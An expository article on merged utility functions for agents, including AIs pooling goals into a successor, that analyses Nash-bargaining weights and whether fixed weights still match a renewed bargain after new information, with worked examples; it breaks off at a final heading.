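# Fixed weights in merged utility functions: do they still match the bargain after new information?

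## What is a merged utility function, and where do its weights come from?

A merged utility function is a weighted sum of the utility functions of two or more parties, which one agent maximizes on behalf of all of them. For two parties, A and B, it looks like this:

W = w_A·u_A + w_B·u_B

Here u_A and u_B measure how well an outcome serves each party's goals. The positive weights w_A and w_B determine how much of one party's utility the agent will give up for the other's. Welfare economists have studied such sums since the 1950s as a way to rank policies for a whole society. Since 2008, the same formula has also appeared in discussions of how AI systems with different goals might pool their resources.

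The formula doesn't specify the weights. The parties can set them by first striking a bargain and then choosing weights that make the agent carry it out. This works at the time of the deal, but the weights stay the same even if the parties later learn that a resource is scarcer than they thought, or that one of them would have done quite well alone. If they bargained again with this information, would they still agree on the outcome that maximizes the old weighted sum?

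### Utility has no natural unit

The kind of utility used here comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s how to turn preferences about risk into numbers. If an agent can rank lotteries as well as sure outcomes, and its rankings follow a few consistency rules (for example, an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z), then each outcome can be given a number so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, used the example of a man who will get either a Buick or a Cadillac on the toss of a coin. His utility for the toss is halfway between his utilities for the two cars.

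Utility numbers have no natural zero or unit. If u describes an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both describe temperature. The choice of zero doesn't matter here, because adding a constant to a sum doesn't change which outcome maximizes it. But we can't weigh a gain of three for A against a loss of two for B until someone decides how many of A's units trade for one of B's. The weights set this exchange rate. If we multiply u_A by ten and divide w_A by ten, the merged function ranks every outcome as before. Equal weights are therefore not automatically fair, since they are equal only relative to the scales someone happened to choose.

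### Trade or merge

The idea that AIs might combine in this way goes back to a mailing-list message, *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), which starts from two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for haggling and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. If they merge, they escape some of those costs but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when a firm's managers pursue their own goals.

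Dai suggested that two AIs could merge without the agency costs by building a third AI, the successor, whose goal is a weighted average of their utility functions. They would then hand over all their information and physical assets to it. Each original AI would only have to check, during construction, that the successor will maximize the agreed function, which Dai thought much easier than verifying the code of an existing AI. Dai also suggested that a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one. Minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves could get the same effect by each adopting the combined function, provided that someone could verify and enforce the agreement.

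That variant only works if everybody adopts the *same* weights. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of how agents who cannot communicate might still cooperate, proved this for parties who each keep control of their own resources and whose contributions simply add up. Suppose A counts its own utility double, while B counts the two utilities equally. At the margin A can then give up one unit of its own utility to produce two for B, and B can give up one unit to produce one for A. Let A give up 1 and B give up 1.5. Both end up half a unit better off, so their original choices had left something on the table. (The proof needs smooth trade-offs. Where the options have kinks, slightly different weights can do no harm.)

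In later forum debates, participants split the problem of conflict into bargaining, which settles what outcome the parties will aim for, and enforcement, which stops anyone from cheating. Building a successor solves enforcement, at least among agents who can inspect its code, but the parties must still bargain over the weights. Within two months of the proposal, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, had described rational AIs that would refuse to merge on these terms, in one case because one wants paperclips and the other staples, and in another because they disagree about the combination of a safe.

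### Why a sum?

The usual argument for having the successor maximize a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, rather than their product or the lower of the two, is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Mongin and Pivato set out its assumptions in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. The preferences of each party, and of whoever chooses for the group, satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The chooser also follows the Pareto principle: if all the parties are indifferent between X and Y, so is the chooser, and if at least one party prefers X and none prefers Y, the chooser prefers X. Under these assumptions, the chooser's utility function is a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, with positive weights, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

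Because the chooser respects unanimity, the chooser's utility can depend only on the parties' utilities. All of these utilities average over lotteries, so a fair coin toss between two outcomes has a utility halfway between theirs for A, for B and for the chooser. Only a linear formula keeps that true. Multiplying the parties' utilities, for example, does not. An outcome that gives A one unit and B nothing has a product of zero, and so does the reverse, but a fair coin toss between them gives each party an expected half unit, for a product of one quarter. An agent who maximizes the product would therefore rank the toss above both of its possible outcomes, which no expected-utility maximizer can do.

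Economists have argued for decades over whether Harsanyi's theorem supports utilitarianism as a moral doctrine. Amartya Sen objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities measure attitudes to risk and need not measure anyone's welfare, so adding them up may have no ethical meaning. Mongin and Pivato consider the question more open than Sen's followers do. The parties to a merger don't have to settle it, because they want an agent that chooses coherently and never passes up something they would all prefer, and they can want this without believing that the sum measures the good. It matters more to them that the theorem requires everyone to attach the same probabilities to events.

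Harsanyi's assumptions guarantee that the weights exist but don't determine their size. Karni and Weymark give the condition under which the weights are unique once the utility scales are fixed: the parties' utilities must be able to vary independently of one another. (If A and B want exactly the same thing, any weights will do.) But unique here means only that a given chooser has one set of weights, which doesn't settle which chooser two parties should build.

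The parties could set the weights by a formula, such as rescaling their utility functions to have the same variance across the available options and then adding them up. Treutlein constructs a small game in which this fails. If both players act in their own interest, each gets a utility of 0. The sum of the rescaled functions is highest at an outcome that gives player 1 a utility of −1 and player 2 a utility of 3 on the original scales, so player 1 would do better to refuse the merger. Since a voluntary merger needs everyone's consent, it makes sense to start with what each party would accept and derive the weights from that.

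### The bargain

Bargaining theory models a negotiation as a set and a point. The feasible set contains every combination of expected utilities that the parties can reach together, including by lottery. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple choosing between the park and the movies. They can always agree to toss a coin, which gives each of them the average of their own two payoffs. Lotteries make the feasible set convex, meaning that the straight line between any two feasible points is also feasible. The Pareto frontier lies along the set's outer edge and consists of the combinations in which no party can gain unless another loses.

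The disagreement point is what each party gets if they make no deal. Any party can bring it about alone by refusing, but every other outcome requires everyone's consent. A party's gain is its utility under the deal minus its utility at the disagreement point.

Where on the frontier will the parties end up? Nash answered by laying down four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet:

- Pareto optimality: the parties don't settle for an outcome if another would make both of them better off.
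- Symmetry: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both sides gain the same.
- Scale invariance: a change in the zero or the unit of someone's utility function makes no difference to what the parties agree on.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear and the agreed outcome is still available, the parties stick with it.

Only one rule meets all four. It picks the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, which is called the Nash product. That outcome is the Nash bargaining solution.

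The last condition is the disputed one. *Bargaining*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the standard defence that removing some of an outcome's competitors only makes that outcome easier to justify. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, cite the economist William Thomson's reply that if the removed options were all good for one particular party, it may be reasonable for the compromise to move against that party. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival rule that gives every party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. Thomson's objection is fair, but Nash's rule also has support that doesn't depend on the disputed condition. Treutlein recounts that economists have modelled two parties who take turns making offers, with some risk after each refusal that the talks collapse. As that risk shrinks towards zero, the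 outcome approaches the Nash solution.

### From the bargain to the weights

Suppose A and B have found their Nash solution, with gains g_A and g_B. Now consider any small feasible change, which alters A's utility by δ_A and B's by δ_B. The product of the gains changes by approximately g_B·δ_A + g_A·δ_B. Since the product is already as large as it can be, this change cannot be positive. Divide by g_A·g_B:

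δ_A/g_A + δ_B/g_B ≤ 0

So no small change can raise the sum u_A/g_A + u_B/g_B. No large change can either. If some distant feasible point had a higher sum, the first small step along the straight line towards it would also raise the sum, and convexity makes that step feasible. The Nash solution therefore maximizes a weighted sum, and its weights are

w_i = 1/(u_i − d_i)

where u_i is party i's utility at the Nash solution and d_i its utility at the disagreement point. These are the Nash weights. In a picture, the points with the same weighted sum form a straight line that touches the frontier at the bargain, and the slope of that tangent, −g_B/g_A, is the rate at which the parties can trade B's utility for A's there.

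Nash's proof contains the same result in different units. He chose units that put the solution at (1, 1), then showed that no feasible point had utilities adding up to more than 2. Converting back to the original units gives the weights 1/g_A and 1/g_B. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, turned this into a general test, in which an outcome is acceptable only if some set of scaling factors for the utilities makes it both equitable and efficient. The Nash weights pass this test because each party's gain multiplied by its weight is exactly 1, and the weighted total is the largest available.

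The party with the bigger gain gets the smaller weight, but the size of a gain depends on the arbitrary unit of utility, and dividing by the gain cancels that unit. More importantly, the weights come after the bargain. Computing 1/(u_i − d_i) requires knowing what the parties have agreed on, so the weights are a record of the deal in a form that a successor can use.

A barter example from Nash's paper is a good test of these weights. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Based on what each thing is worth to each of them, Nash's solution is for Bill to give up everything except the box and Jack to give up everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the Nash weights are 1/12 and 1/5, or 5 to 12. A successor with these weights, given all nine things, would pass each one to whoever adds more to the weighted sum. The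 knife is worth 6 to Bill and 2 to Jack, so it counts for 30 in Bill's hands and 24 in Jack's, and Bill gets it. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so it counts for 10 in Bill's hands and 12 in Jack's, and Jack gets it. Dividing all nine things this way reproduces Nash's swap exactly.

Equal weights don't produce the same swap. Bill keeps the ball, and the weighted sum is the same whoever gets the whip, the bat and the hat. Jack gains at most 4, and if Bill gets all three, Jack ends up 2 worse off than with no trade. But any ratio between 1 to 3 and 1 to 2 yields the same swap as 5 to 12, because the frontier has a corner at that point and many straight lines can touch a corner. Treutlein notes that only one ratio fits where the frontier is smooth.

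### One unit to divide

In the simplest smooth case, A and B divide one unit of a resource. A gets a share s and B gets the rest, 1 − s. Their utilities are √s and √(1 − s), and if they fail to agree both get nothing, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). Kıbrıs uses the same numbers for a country negotiating over tariffs with the European Union. The square root represents diminishing returns. The first quarter of the resource gives A half a unit of utility, and the other three quarters together give A another half.

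The frontier is a quarter circle because the squares of the two utilities add up to 1. It bulges outward, so lotteries don't help here. Tossing a coin for the whole resource gives each party an expected utility of 0.5, while an even split gives each 0.707 for certain.

The Nash product is √s·√(1 − s), which is largest at s = 1/2. Both gains are then about 0.707, so both Nash weights are 1/0.707, or about 1.414. Only their ratio matters, so the weights are 1:1. A successor with these weights maximizes √s + √(1 − s). This sum is largest where a little more of the resource is worth as much to A as to B. That happens when 1/(2√s) = 1/(2√(1 − s)), which gives s = 1/2, so the successor chooses the same split as the bargain.

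For other weights the successor gives A the share

s = w_A²/(w_A² + w_B²)

so that weights of 2:1 hand A four fifths of the resource (utilities 0.894 and 0.447), and weights of 3:1 hand A nine tenths. The weights enter as squares, which means that a modest mistake in them moves a good deal of the resource.

Rachmilevitch compares Nash's solution with the plain sum of utilities and with strict equality, and shows that all three pick the even split when the two parties' utilities are the same power of their shares. So A and B have no reason to disagree at the start, whichever of these standards they favour.

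Economists call judgements made before new information arrives ex ante and those made afterwards ex post. An agent is dynamically consistent if, after learning something, it still chooses what it had planned to choose in that event. Once the parties have new information, they could leave everything to the successor and its fixed weights, or they could bargain again, applying Nash's rule to their current options, beliefs and disagreement point. Treutlein assumes that new information never changes the compromise, because the parties may be able to bind themselves or may never learn enough for it to matter. But there is reason to doubt that the weights that reproduce today's bargain will in general also reproduce a later one. Pivato (2009), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, cites a 1981 result by the economist Roger Myerson, who showed that maximizing the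 plain sum of utilities is the only bargaining solution with a certain "time independence" when the parties face a lottery over future bargaining problems, whereas Nash's rule maximizes a product.

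## When do fixed weights stop matching a new bargain?

Suppose A and B have merged, and then one of them becomes better at using the resource or gets a better alternative to the deal. Nobody foresaw or provided for this change. Does the successor still choose what A and B would agree to if they bargained again?

### Equal weighted gains

Call a party's gain multiplied by its weight its weighted gain. At the merger both weighted gains are 1, because each Nash weight is one divided by the gain. After the change, take the outcome that the successor now chooses and work out the weighted gains there. If they are positive and still equal to each other, a new bargain would produce the same outcome:

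w_A·(u_A − d_A) = w_B·(u_B − d_B)

The proof is short. Let g_A and g_B be the gains at the successor's choice, and let both weighted gains equal c. Take any other feasible outcome in which both parties gain, with gains h_A and h_B. The successor has already picked the highest weighted sum, so w_A·h_A + w_B·h_B is at most 2c. Two positive numbers that add up to at most 2c have a product of at most c². Therefore

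w_A·h_A · w_B·h_B ≤ c² = w_A·g_A · w_B·g_B

and dividing by w_A·w_B shows that no other outcome has a larger Nash product.

Conversely, if the successor's choice matches the new bargain at a point where the frontier is smooth, its weighted gains must be equal, because only weights in the same ratio as the Nash weights fit the Nash solution there. Since the weights never change, A's gain must still be the same multiple of B's as it was at the merger.

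In *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights*, Matveenko states the result for any number of parties as a version of Shapley's test. The weights are unknown in that version, but a successor's weights are already settled, so the parties have to check whether the old weights still pass the test.

*The Nash bargaining solution* (Rachmilevitch, 2023) gives a condition for dividing a resource that leads to the same test. Let u and v be the two parties' utilities from their shares, and let u′ and v′ be the extra utility each would get from a little more of the resource. If both parties get zero utility without a deal, the Nash division satisfies u′/u = v′/v, while the division with the highest unweighted sum of utilities satisfies u′ = v′. With weights w_A and w_B, the second condition becomes w_A·u′ = w_B·v′. An outcome can satisfy both this and the Nash condition only if w_A·u = w_B·v, meaning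 the weighted gains are equal.

The test also shows which way a new bargain would go. With two parties, Rachmilevitch notes, the Nash solution always lies between the outcome with the highest sum of utilities and the outcome where the utilities are equal. We can apply this to the weighted utilities, because the Nash solution doesn't depend on anyone's scale. So if A's weighted gain is larger at the successor's choice, a new bargain would move towards B. (With three parties this can fail. Rachmilevitch constructs a case in which one party gets more from the Nash solution than from either of the other two.)

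### A becomes more productive

In the earlier example, A and B divide one unit of resource, with utilities √s and √(1 − s) and weights of 1:1, and each gets zero utility if they disagree. Now A finds a way to get k times as much utility from any share, so its utility becomes k√s.

The successor maximizes k√s + √(1 − s). This is the sum it would have maximized at the old productivity with weights of k:1, so A's share is k²/(1 + k²). Renewed bargaining maximizes k√s·√(1 − s). The factor k multiplies every possible product equally without changing which is largest, so A's share is still 1/2.

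| A's productivity (k) | A's share, fixed weights | Utilities (A, B), fixed weights | Utilities (A, B), renewed bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.224, 0.894 | 0.354, 0.707 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.707, 0.707 | 0.707, 0.707 |
| 1.1 | 54.8% | 0.814, 0.673 | 0.778, 0.707 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.789, 0.447 | 1.414, 0.707 |
| 10 | 99% | 9.950, 0.100 | 7.071, 0.707 |

At k = 2, the weighted gains under the old weights are 1.789 and 0.447, so the test fails by a wide margin. To match the new bargain, the successor would need weights in the ratio 1/1.414 to 1/0.707, or 1:2. In general, it would need a ratio of 1:k, which exactly cancels A's extra productivity.

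B loses more than a third of its utility here although nothing about B has changed. The resource is worth more in A's hands, so the successor is right to move it there at the agreed exchange rate. The weighted sum is 2.236 under the fixed weights, against 2.121 at an even split. Fixed weights can also hurt A. If A's productivity halves, the successor cuts A's share from a half to a fifth, so A loses utility from both the lower productivity and the smaller share.

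Renewed bargaining protects B in this example, but it can leave a party worse off when better options become available. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) gives a case, based on an observation by Kalai and Smorodinsky, in which the feasible set only grows, yet the Nash solution moves from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65). Fixed weights wouldn't give the second party more than this if the disagreement point is (0, 0), because the first bargain gives weights of 1:1, and on the larger set these weights give the second party at most 0.65.

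*A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) measures the distance between bargaining solutions after rescaling every problem so that each party gets 0 without a deal and 1 at its best feasible outcome. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are never more than about 0.37 apart. The outcome with the highest plain sum can be almost 0.71 away from both when the frontier is nearly flat and the sum slightly favours one party. A successor with fixed weights, however, doesn't rescale the utilities for each problem. On the same scale, the gap between the two rules in the square-root example is 0.32 at k = 2 and approaches 0.77 as k grows, which is more than the maximum for a sum rescaled for each problem.

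### B gets a better alternative

Now put A's productivity back to 1 and suppose that B could get a utility of 0.5 without A, perhaps because another partner has turned up. (This assumes that B could still take up the offer after handing over its resources, or that the parties would bargain as if it could.)

The successor still splits the resource evenly. The disagreement point doesn't appear in the merged utility function, and it affected the weights only once, when the parties computed them. Renewed bargaining takes the new alternative into account. On the frontier A's utility is √(1 − u_B²), so the Nash product is

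√(1 − u_B²)·(u_B − 0.5)

which is largest when 2u_B² − 0.5u_B − 1 = 0. The solution is u_B ≈ 0.843, up from 0.707, and A's utility falls to 0.538. B now holds about 71% of the resource.

At the even split, A gains 0.707 from the deal and B only 0.207, so the weighted gains are far from equal. The weights would have to change to about 1:1.57 to match the new bargain. B still does better under the fixed weights than alone, so it has no reason to leave the deal, but it gets less than it could now negotiate.

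When A's productivity rose, the successor moved the resource towards A, though a new bargain would have left it alone. When B's alternative improved, a new bargain would have moved the resource towards B, but the successor left it where it was. If both changes happen at once, both make the fixed weights worse for B than a new bargain. If A instead becomes less productive while B's alternative improves, the successor and a new bargain both move the resource towards B, and the two allocations may end up close by luck.

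### A kink in the frontier

In both examples the frontier is smooth, so even a tiny change in A's productivity or B's alternative makes the fixed weights stop matching the new bargain. If the frontier has a kink, the weights can still match after a small change. Suppose A and B can each have half of the resource without loss, but half of anything they transfer away from that split is lost. The frontier then has a corner at the even split.

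With weights of 1:1, the successor will take a little from B only if what reaches A is worth more than what B gives up. Only half gets through, so A must be more than twice as productive as B. Likewise, the successor will take from A only if A is less than half as productive as B. For any k between 0.5 and 2, both the successor and renewed bargaining keep the even split. B's alternative also has to improve by a fair amount before a new bargain would change the split. The split would stay even until A's gain is more than twice B's, which happens when B's disagreement utility passes 0.354.

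This is why equal weighted gains are sufficient but not always necessary for the fixed weights to match the new bargain. At k = 1.5 the weighted gains are 1.061 and 0.707, yet the chosen point stays the same. At a kink, it's enough for the old weights and the new Nash weights to both be in the range that supports that point.

Nash's barter between Bill and Jack, where the weights are 5 for Bill and 12 for Jack, has a kink of this kind. The successor would make the same swap if the value of everything to Bill rose or fell by up to 20%. If it rose by 25%, the ball's weighted value would be 12.5 with Bill and 12 with Jack, so Bill would keep the ball and Jack's gain would drop from 5 to 4. A new bargain would leave Jack's gain at 5. Mergers over a few indivisible assets should therefore be less sensitive to small news than mergers over something finely divisible, but when the allocation does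 change, a whole asset goes to the other side.

### Units and exchange rates

Scale invariance explains the result of the productivity example. Doubling A's productivity produces the same numbers as halving the unit of A's utility. Nash's rule uses only the current feasible set and disagreement point, so it gives the same result in both cases. The two cases differ for the successor, because halving A's unit requires halving A's weight to keep the merged function describing the same deal. When A really becomes more productive, nobody adjusts the weight, and each of A's extra units counts in full.

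The doubling reflects A's own preferences. In the old situation, A would have been indifferent between keeping its share for certain and tossing a coin for either the same share at twice the productivity or nothing. The fixed weights preserve this comparison between the old situation and the new one, while Nash's rule, applied after the news, doesn't use it.

The Nash bargain maximizes the product of the gains, which, as Nakada and Nakamura point out, is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms. The logarithm of k√s is log k + log √s, so A's extra productivity only adds a constant. The slope of log g is 1/g, so the Nash weights are the slopes of the two logarithms at the original bargain. A successor with fixed weights keeps using these slopes after the gains have changed. If someone supplied it with the current disagreement point, it could match the new bargains by maximizing the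 sum of logarithms instead, but it would no longer be an expected-utility maximizer.

### Rationalized but not generated

A discussion on the forum LessWrong concerned much the same point. abramdemski (2018), in *Complete Class*, argued that a group picking a Pareto-optimal outcome must be maximizing a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The slope of the Pareto frontier at that outcome determines the weights.

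A commenter, jessicata, objected that this shows only that a weighted sum can rationalize the outcome, not that it can generate it. In the commenter's example, Nash bargaining, one can always find weights that make the Nash solution optimal once the parties have reached it, but those weights played no part in reaching it. The post's author basically agreed. Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* likewise treats the weights as something to reverse-engineer from the outcome.

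The objection is right about any series of bargains. In the square-root example the Nash solution needs weights of 1:1 when k = 1, 1:2 when k = 2 and 1:10 when k = 10. Somebody who knows each outcome can supply the right weights afterwards, but no single pair of weights would have produced all three outcomes. The objection has less force against a single merger. If the frontier curves everywhere, the Nash weights single out the agreed outcome, so a successor that has them can generate it without knowing anything about the bargain. (On a flat stretch of frontier, many outcomes tie for the highest weighted sum.)

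Economists usually call a bargaining rule "rationalizable" if one preference ordering explains its choices in every feasible set. Nash's rule meets this standard because the Nash product provides such an ordering. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) instead requires the preference to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms but allows a different preference for each feasible set. Nash's rule can also meet that standard on curved frontiers, with new weights for each set, but Peitler shows that it fails when two parties want the same indivisible item. A merged utility function with fixed weights satisfies the axioms and applies the same preference to every feasible set. The changing weights in the square-root example show that no such function can match Nash's rule in every feasible set.

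The successor could try to repair its own weights with a procedure Matveenko studies, but the procedure doesn't always converge. It finds the frontier point where the weighted gains are equal under the current weights, takes the weights that support that point, and repeats. If it converges, it converges to the Nash solution. In the square-root example with k = 2, weights of 1:1 lead to a share of 20% for A, which needs weights of 1:4. Those weights lead to a share of 80%, which needs weights of 1:1 again, so the procedure alternates between these two shares and never reaches the even split. This example is on the boundary of Matveenko's stability condition. When returns diminish more slowly than the square root, the procedure converges if it starts close enough to the solution, and when they diminish faster, it moves away. The successor would do better to find the new Nash solution directly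 and compute the weights from it, but then it would be bargaining again on the parties' behalf.

### Changes that leave the match intact

Fixed weights still match a new bargain after many kinds of new information. If A receives a windfall it would have had with or without the deal, its utility and its disagreement utility rise by the same amount, so its gain and the outcome stay the same. If neither party has anything to fall back on and both become twice as productive, both gains double and the split stays even. The weights also still match if both parties' alternatives improve by the same weighted value. In the square-root example, A and B could each acquire an alternative worth 0.2, and a new bargain would still be an even split.

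A scarcer resource doesn't change the match if both parties' utilities are the same power of what they receive, such as the square root. The successor and a new bargain then both divide the resource in half, whatever the amount. But if A's utility is the square root of what it receives and B's is the fourth root, Rachmilevitch's condition gives A two thirds of the resource, however much there is. If the parties set the weights for one unit and then discover that only a quarter of a unit exists, the successor gives A 54% of it. B's returns diminish faster, so the first small amounts count for more under the agreed weights when they go to B.

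Losing options that neither party was going to use makes no difference, because the agreed outcome still passes the test. New options also make no difference if none has a higher weighted sum than the current choice. The parties can therefore ignore a new option, even one that is much better for A, if B would lose more from it than A would gain at the old exchange rate.

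## Which is inconsistent, the successor or the bargaining rule?

So far the news has taken A and B by surprise. But suppose they know at the merger that one of them will become more productive, and just don't know which. They can then agree in advance on what to do in each case, and once the news arrives we can check whether the successor and a new bargain stick to the plan. Assume that A and B have thought of all the possible news and attach the same probabilities to it. (Some of the results below fail if their probabilities differ.)

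### The successor keeps to its plan

A contingent plan specifies an outcome for each state, meaning each way the uncertainty might turn out. Let p_t be the probability of state t, and let a_t and b_t be the utilities that the plan gives A and B in that state. The merged utility function gives the whole plan a value of

w_A·Σ p_t·a_t + w_B·Σ p_t·b_t = Σ p_t·(w_A·a_t + w_B·b_t)

The right-hand side has one bracket for each state, and the outcome planned for a state affects only that state's bracket. The successor can therefore find the best plan by maximizing each bracket separately. When state t occurs, it has to maximize the same bracket it maximized when planning for t, so it chooses the outcome it had planned. If the news only rules out some states, their terms disappear and the remaining probabilities all grow by the same factor, which doesn't change the best choice in any remaining state.

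The successor is therefore dynamically consistent, as it would be with any fixed weights, even very unfair ones. If A and B choose the weights by bargaining over whole plans, each gain in the formula for the Nash weights is an expected gain over the states.

### A coin decides who becomes more productive

In the square-root example, suppose a fair coin toss decides whose productivity doubles. Before the toss, the two sides are in identical positions, so the Nash weights are 1:1. After the toss, the successor gives 80% of the resource to the more productive side, while a new bargain would split it evenly.

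| | Utilities (A, B) if A's productivity doubles | Utilities (A, B) if B's productivity doubles | Expected utilities (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 1.789, 0.447 | 0.447, 1.789 | 1.118, 1.118 |
| Renewed bargaining | 1.414, 0.707 | 0.707, 1.414 | 1.061, 1.061 |

Before the toss, both parties prefer the fixed weights. Most of the resource will go to whoever can do more with it, and each has an even chance of being that party. On average, this is worth about 5% more to each than an even split.

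Nash's rule also selects the 80–20 plan if A and B apply it before the toss, because no other plan has a larger product of expected gains. If they apply it again after the toss, it gives an even split, so they depart from their original plan.

The reason is that the Nash product doesn't split up by state. Let a₁ and b₁ be the gains if A's productivity doubles, and a₂ and b₂ the gains if B's does. The product of the expected gains is

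(½a₁ + ½a₂)·(½b₁ + ½b₂) = ¼·(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)

The last two terms multiply a gain in one state by a gain in the other. Under the 80–20 plan, a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ are 0.8 each, a₁b₂ is 3.2 and a₂b₁ is 0.2, for a total of 5. An even split raises a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ to 1 each and a₂b₁ to 0.5, but a₁b₂ falls to 2, so the total drops to 4.5. Before the toss, B can accept a small share in the state where A is productive because B gets a large one in the other state. After the toss, the rule maximizes only a₁b₁ or a₂b₂, which doesn't depend on what B would have received in the other state.

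So the successor and the early bargain agree with each other, and it's the renewed bargain that disagrees with both.

### Efficient plans have fixed weights

A participant in a forum debate on bargaining theory showed that no other way of renewing the bargain avoids this loss unless it keeps the same weights in every state. In the debate's example, two players can share a few euros, or one of them can have an aircraft carrier, but they don't yet know which of them will be offered the carrier. If they wait to find out and then apply the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the player with the offer gets a half chance of the carrier and the other gets a half chance of three euros. Before they know who will get the offer, this plan gives each player a quarter of a carrier and 75 cents on average. They would both do better to agree in advance that whoever gets the offer takes the carrier, which gives each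 of them half a carrier on average.

The general claim is that a plan is Pareto optimal before the news only if it maximizes U1 + μU2 in every state, where U1 and U2 are the players' utilities and the exchange rate μ is the *same* in every state. If μ is positive, every plan that does this is also Pareto optimal. A plan that was better for both players would have a higher expected sum, and so a higher sum in at least one state, which is impossible because the original plan already has the highest sum available in each state.

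To prove that there are no other efficient plans, take any plan that is Pareto optimal before the news. As at any point on a Pareto frontier, the slope there supplies a μ for which no plan has a higher expected sum. Suppose that in one state the plan nevertheless passed up an outcome with a higher U1 + μU2. Changing the plan in that state alone would then raise the expected sum, which is impossible. (At the very ends of the frontier μ can be zero or infinite, and if several outcomes tie for the highest sum the players also need a rule for breaking ties.)

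An even split after the coin toss is still Pareto optimal when judged at that point. As another participant in the debate pointed out, a deal's efficiency depends on what the players know when they judge it. The proof also doesn't determine the right μ. The players still have to bargain over it once, and each will want an exchange rate that favours its own utility.

### Insurance against the news

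The loss from renewed bargaining also occurs in cases other than coin tosses and changes in productivity. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2019) describes a laptop maker and a chip supplier who bargain over future profits. Laptops with old components will earn $12 million with any chip. Laptops with new components will earn $15 million with a new chip but $9 million with an old one. Each firm knows whether its own part will be new and thinks the other's is equally likely to be old or new. The maker cares only about its expected profit, while the supplier dislikes risk, and its utility is the square root of what it receives.

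Applying Nash's rule in each state gives the supplier a third of the profit, which is $3 million, $4 million or $5 million depending on the state. A supplier with an old chip faces an even gamble between $3 million and $4 million, and would rather have $3.5 million for certain. A supplier with a new chip would also swap its gamble between $4 million and $5 million for a certain $4.5 million. The maker can offer both swaps and still expect $8 million, whichever components it has. So a contract that copies the Nash solution in every state misses a chance to insure the supplier.

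De Clippel and colleagues prove that, if the frontiers are smooth, such contracts are inefficient in all but special cases when the parties sign them. Even an efficient contract becomes inefficient if one party's utility is multiplied by a constant in a single state, as long as each party has at least two possible types. Doubling A's productivity on the toss of a coin is such a change.

A successor with fixed weights provides the insurance automatically. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that neither firm knows anything about the parts when they merge, and that all four combinations are equally likely. The average profit is $12 million. The Nash bargain over expected utilities pays the supplier $4 million and leaves the maker an average of $8 million. In millions of dollars, the gains are 8 for the maker and √4 = 2 for the supplier, so the Nash weights are 1/8 and 1/2, or 1:4. If the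 profit turns out to be M and the supplier receives x, the successor maximizes

(M − x) + 4√x

which is largest at x = 4 for any M in the example. The supplier gets $4 million in every state and the maker bears all the risk, which it doesn't mind. After a bad year, the supplier's payment will look generous beside the $3 million that a new bargain would give it, and after a good year it will look stingy beside $5 million.

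### Myerson's two theorems

Myerson approached the same question from the other side, by asking which rules would make it harmless to settle before or after the uncertainty is resolved. Suppose that A and B will face the feasible set S with probability p and the feasible set T otherwise. Let F(S) stand for the utilities that a rule gives the parties in S. If they wait, they can expect p·F(S) + (1 − p)·F(T). If they settle now, they choose among contingent plans, and the expected utilities of all these plans form a set of their own, written pS + (1 − p)T. Myerson's linearity condition requires the two methods to give the same result:

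F(pS + (1 − p)T) = p·F(S) + (1 − p)·F(T)

The concavity condition is weaker. It requires only that settling early leave no party worse off than waiting would, whereas the equality requires every party to do exactly as well either way.

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that a rule satisfying linearity and Pareto optimality must be utilitarian, meaning it maximizes a weighted sum of the parties' utilities with fixed weights. A rule satisfying concavity, Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. An egalitarian rule equalizes the parties' gains on some fixed scale.

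Equal gains satisfy concavity because the parties can agree early to whatever they would have done by waiting. If A and B would each gain 3 in one state and 5 in the other, that plan also gives them equal expected gains, so the best early deal with equal expected gains is at least as good for both. In the coin-toss example, equalizing gains after the toss gives the more productive party 20% of the resource and leaves both parties with 0.894 in either state. Equalizing expected gains before the toss gives each party 1.118, so both prefer to settle early. Prettenthaler (2008), in *Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms*, quotes Myerson's remark that with a concave rule "timing would never be a cause for dispute".

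Nash's rule is Pareto optimal and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian. Myerson's theorem therefore implies that it fails concavity, so in some situations a party does worse by settling early.

### When one party would rather wait

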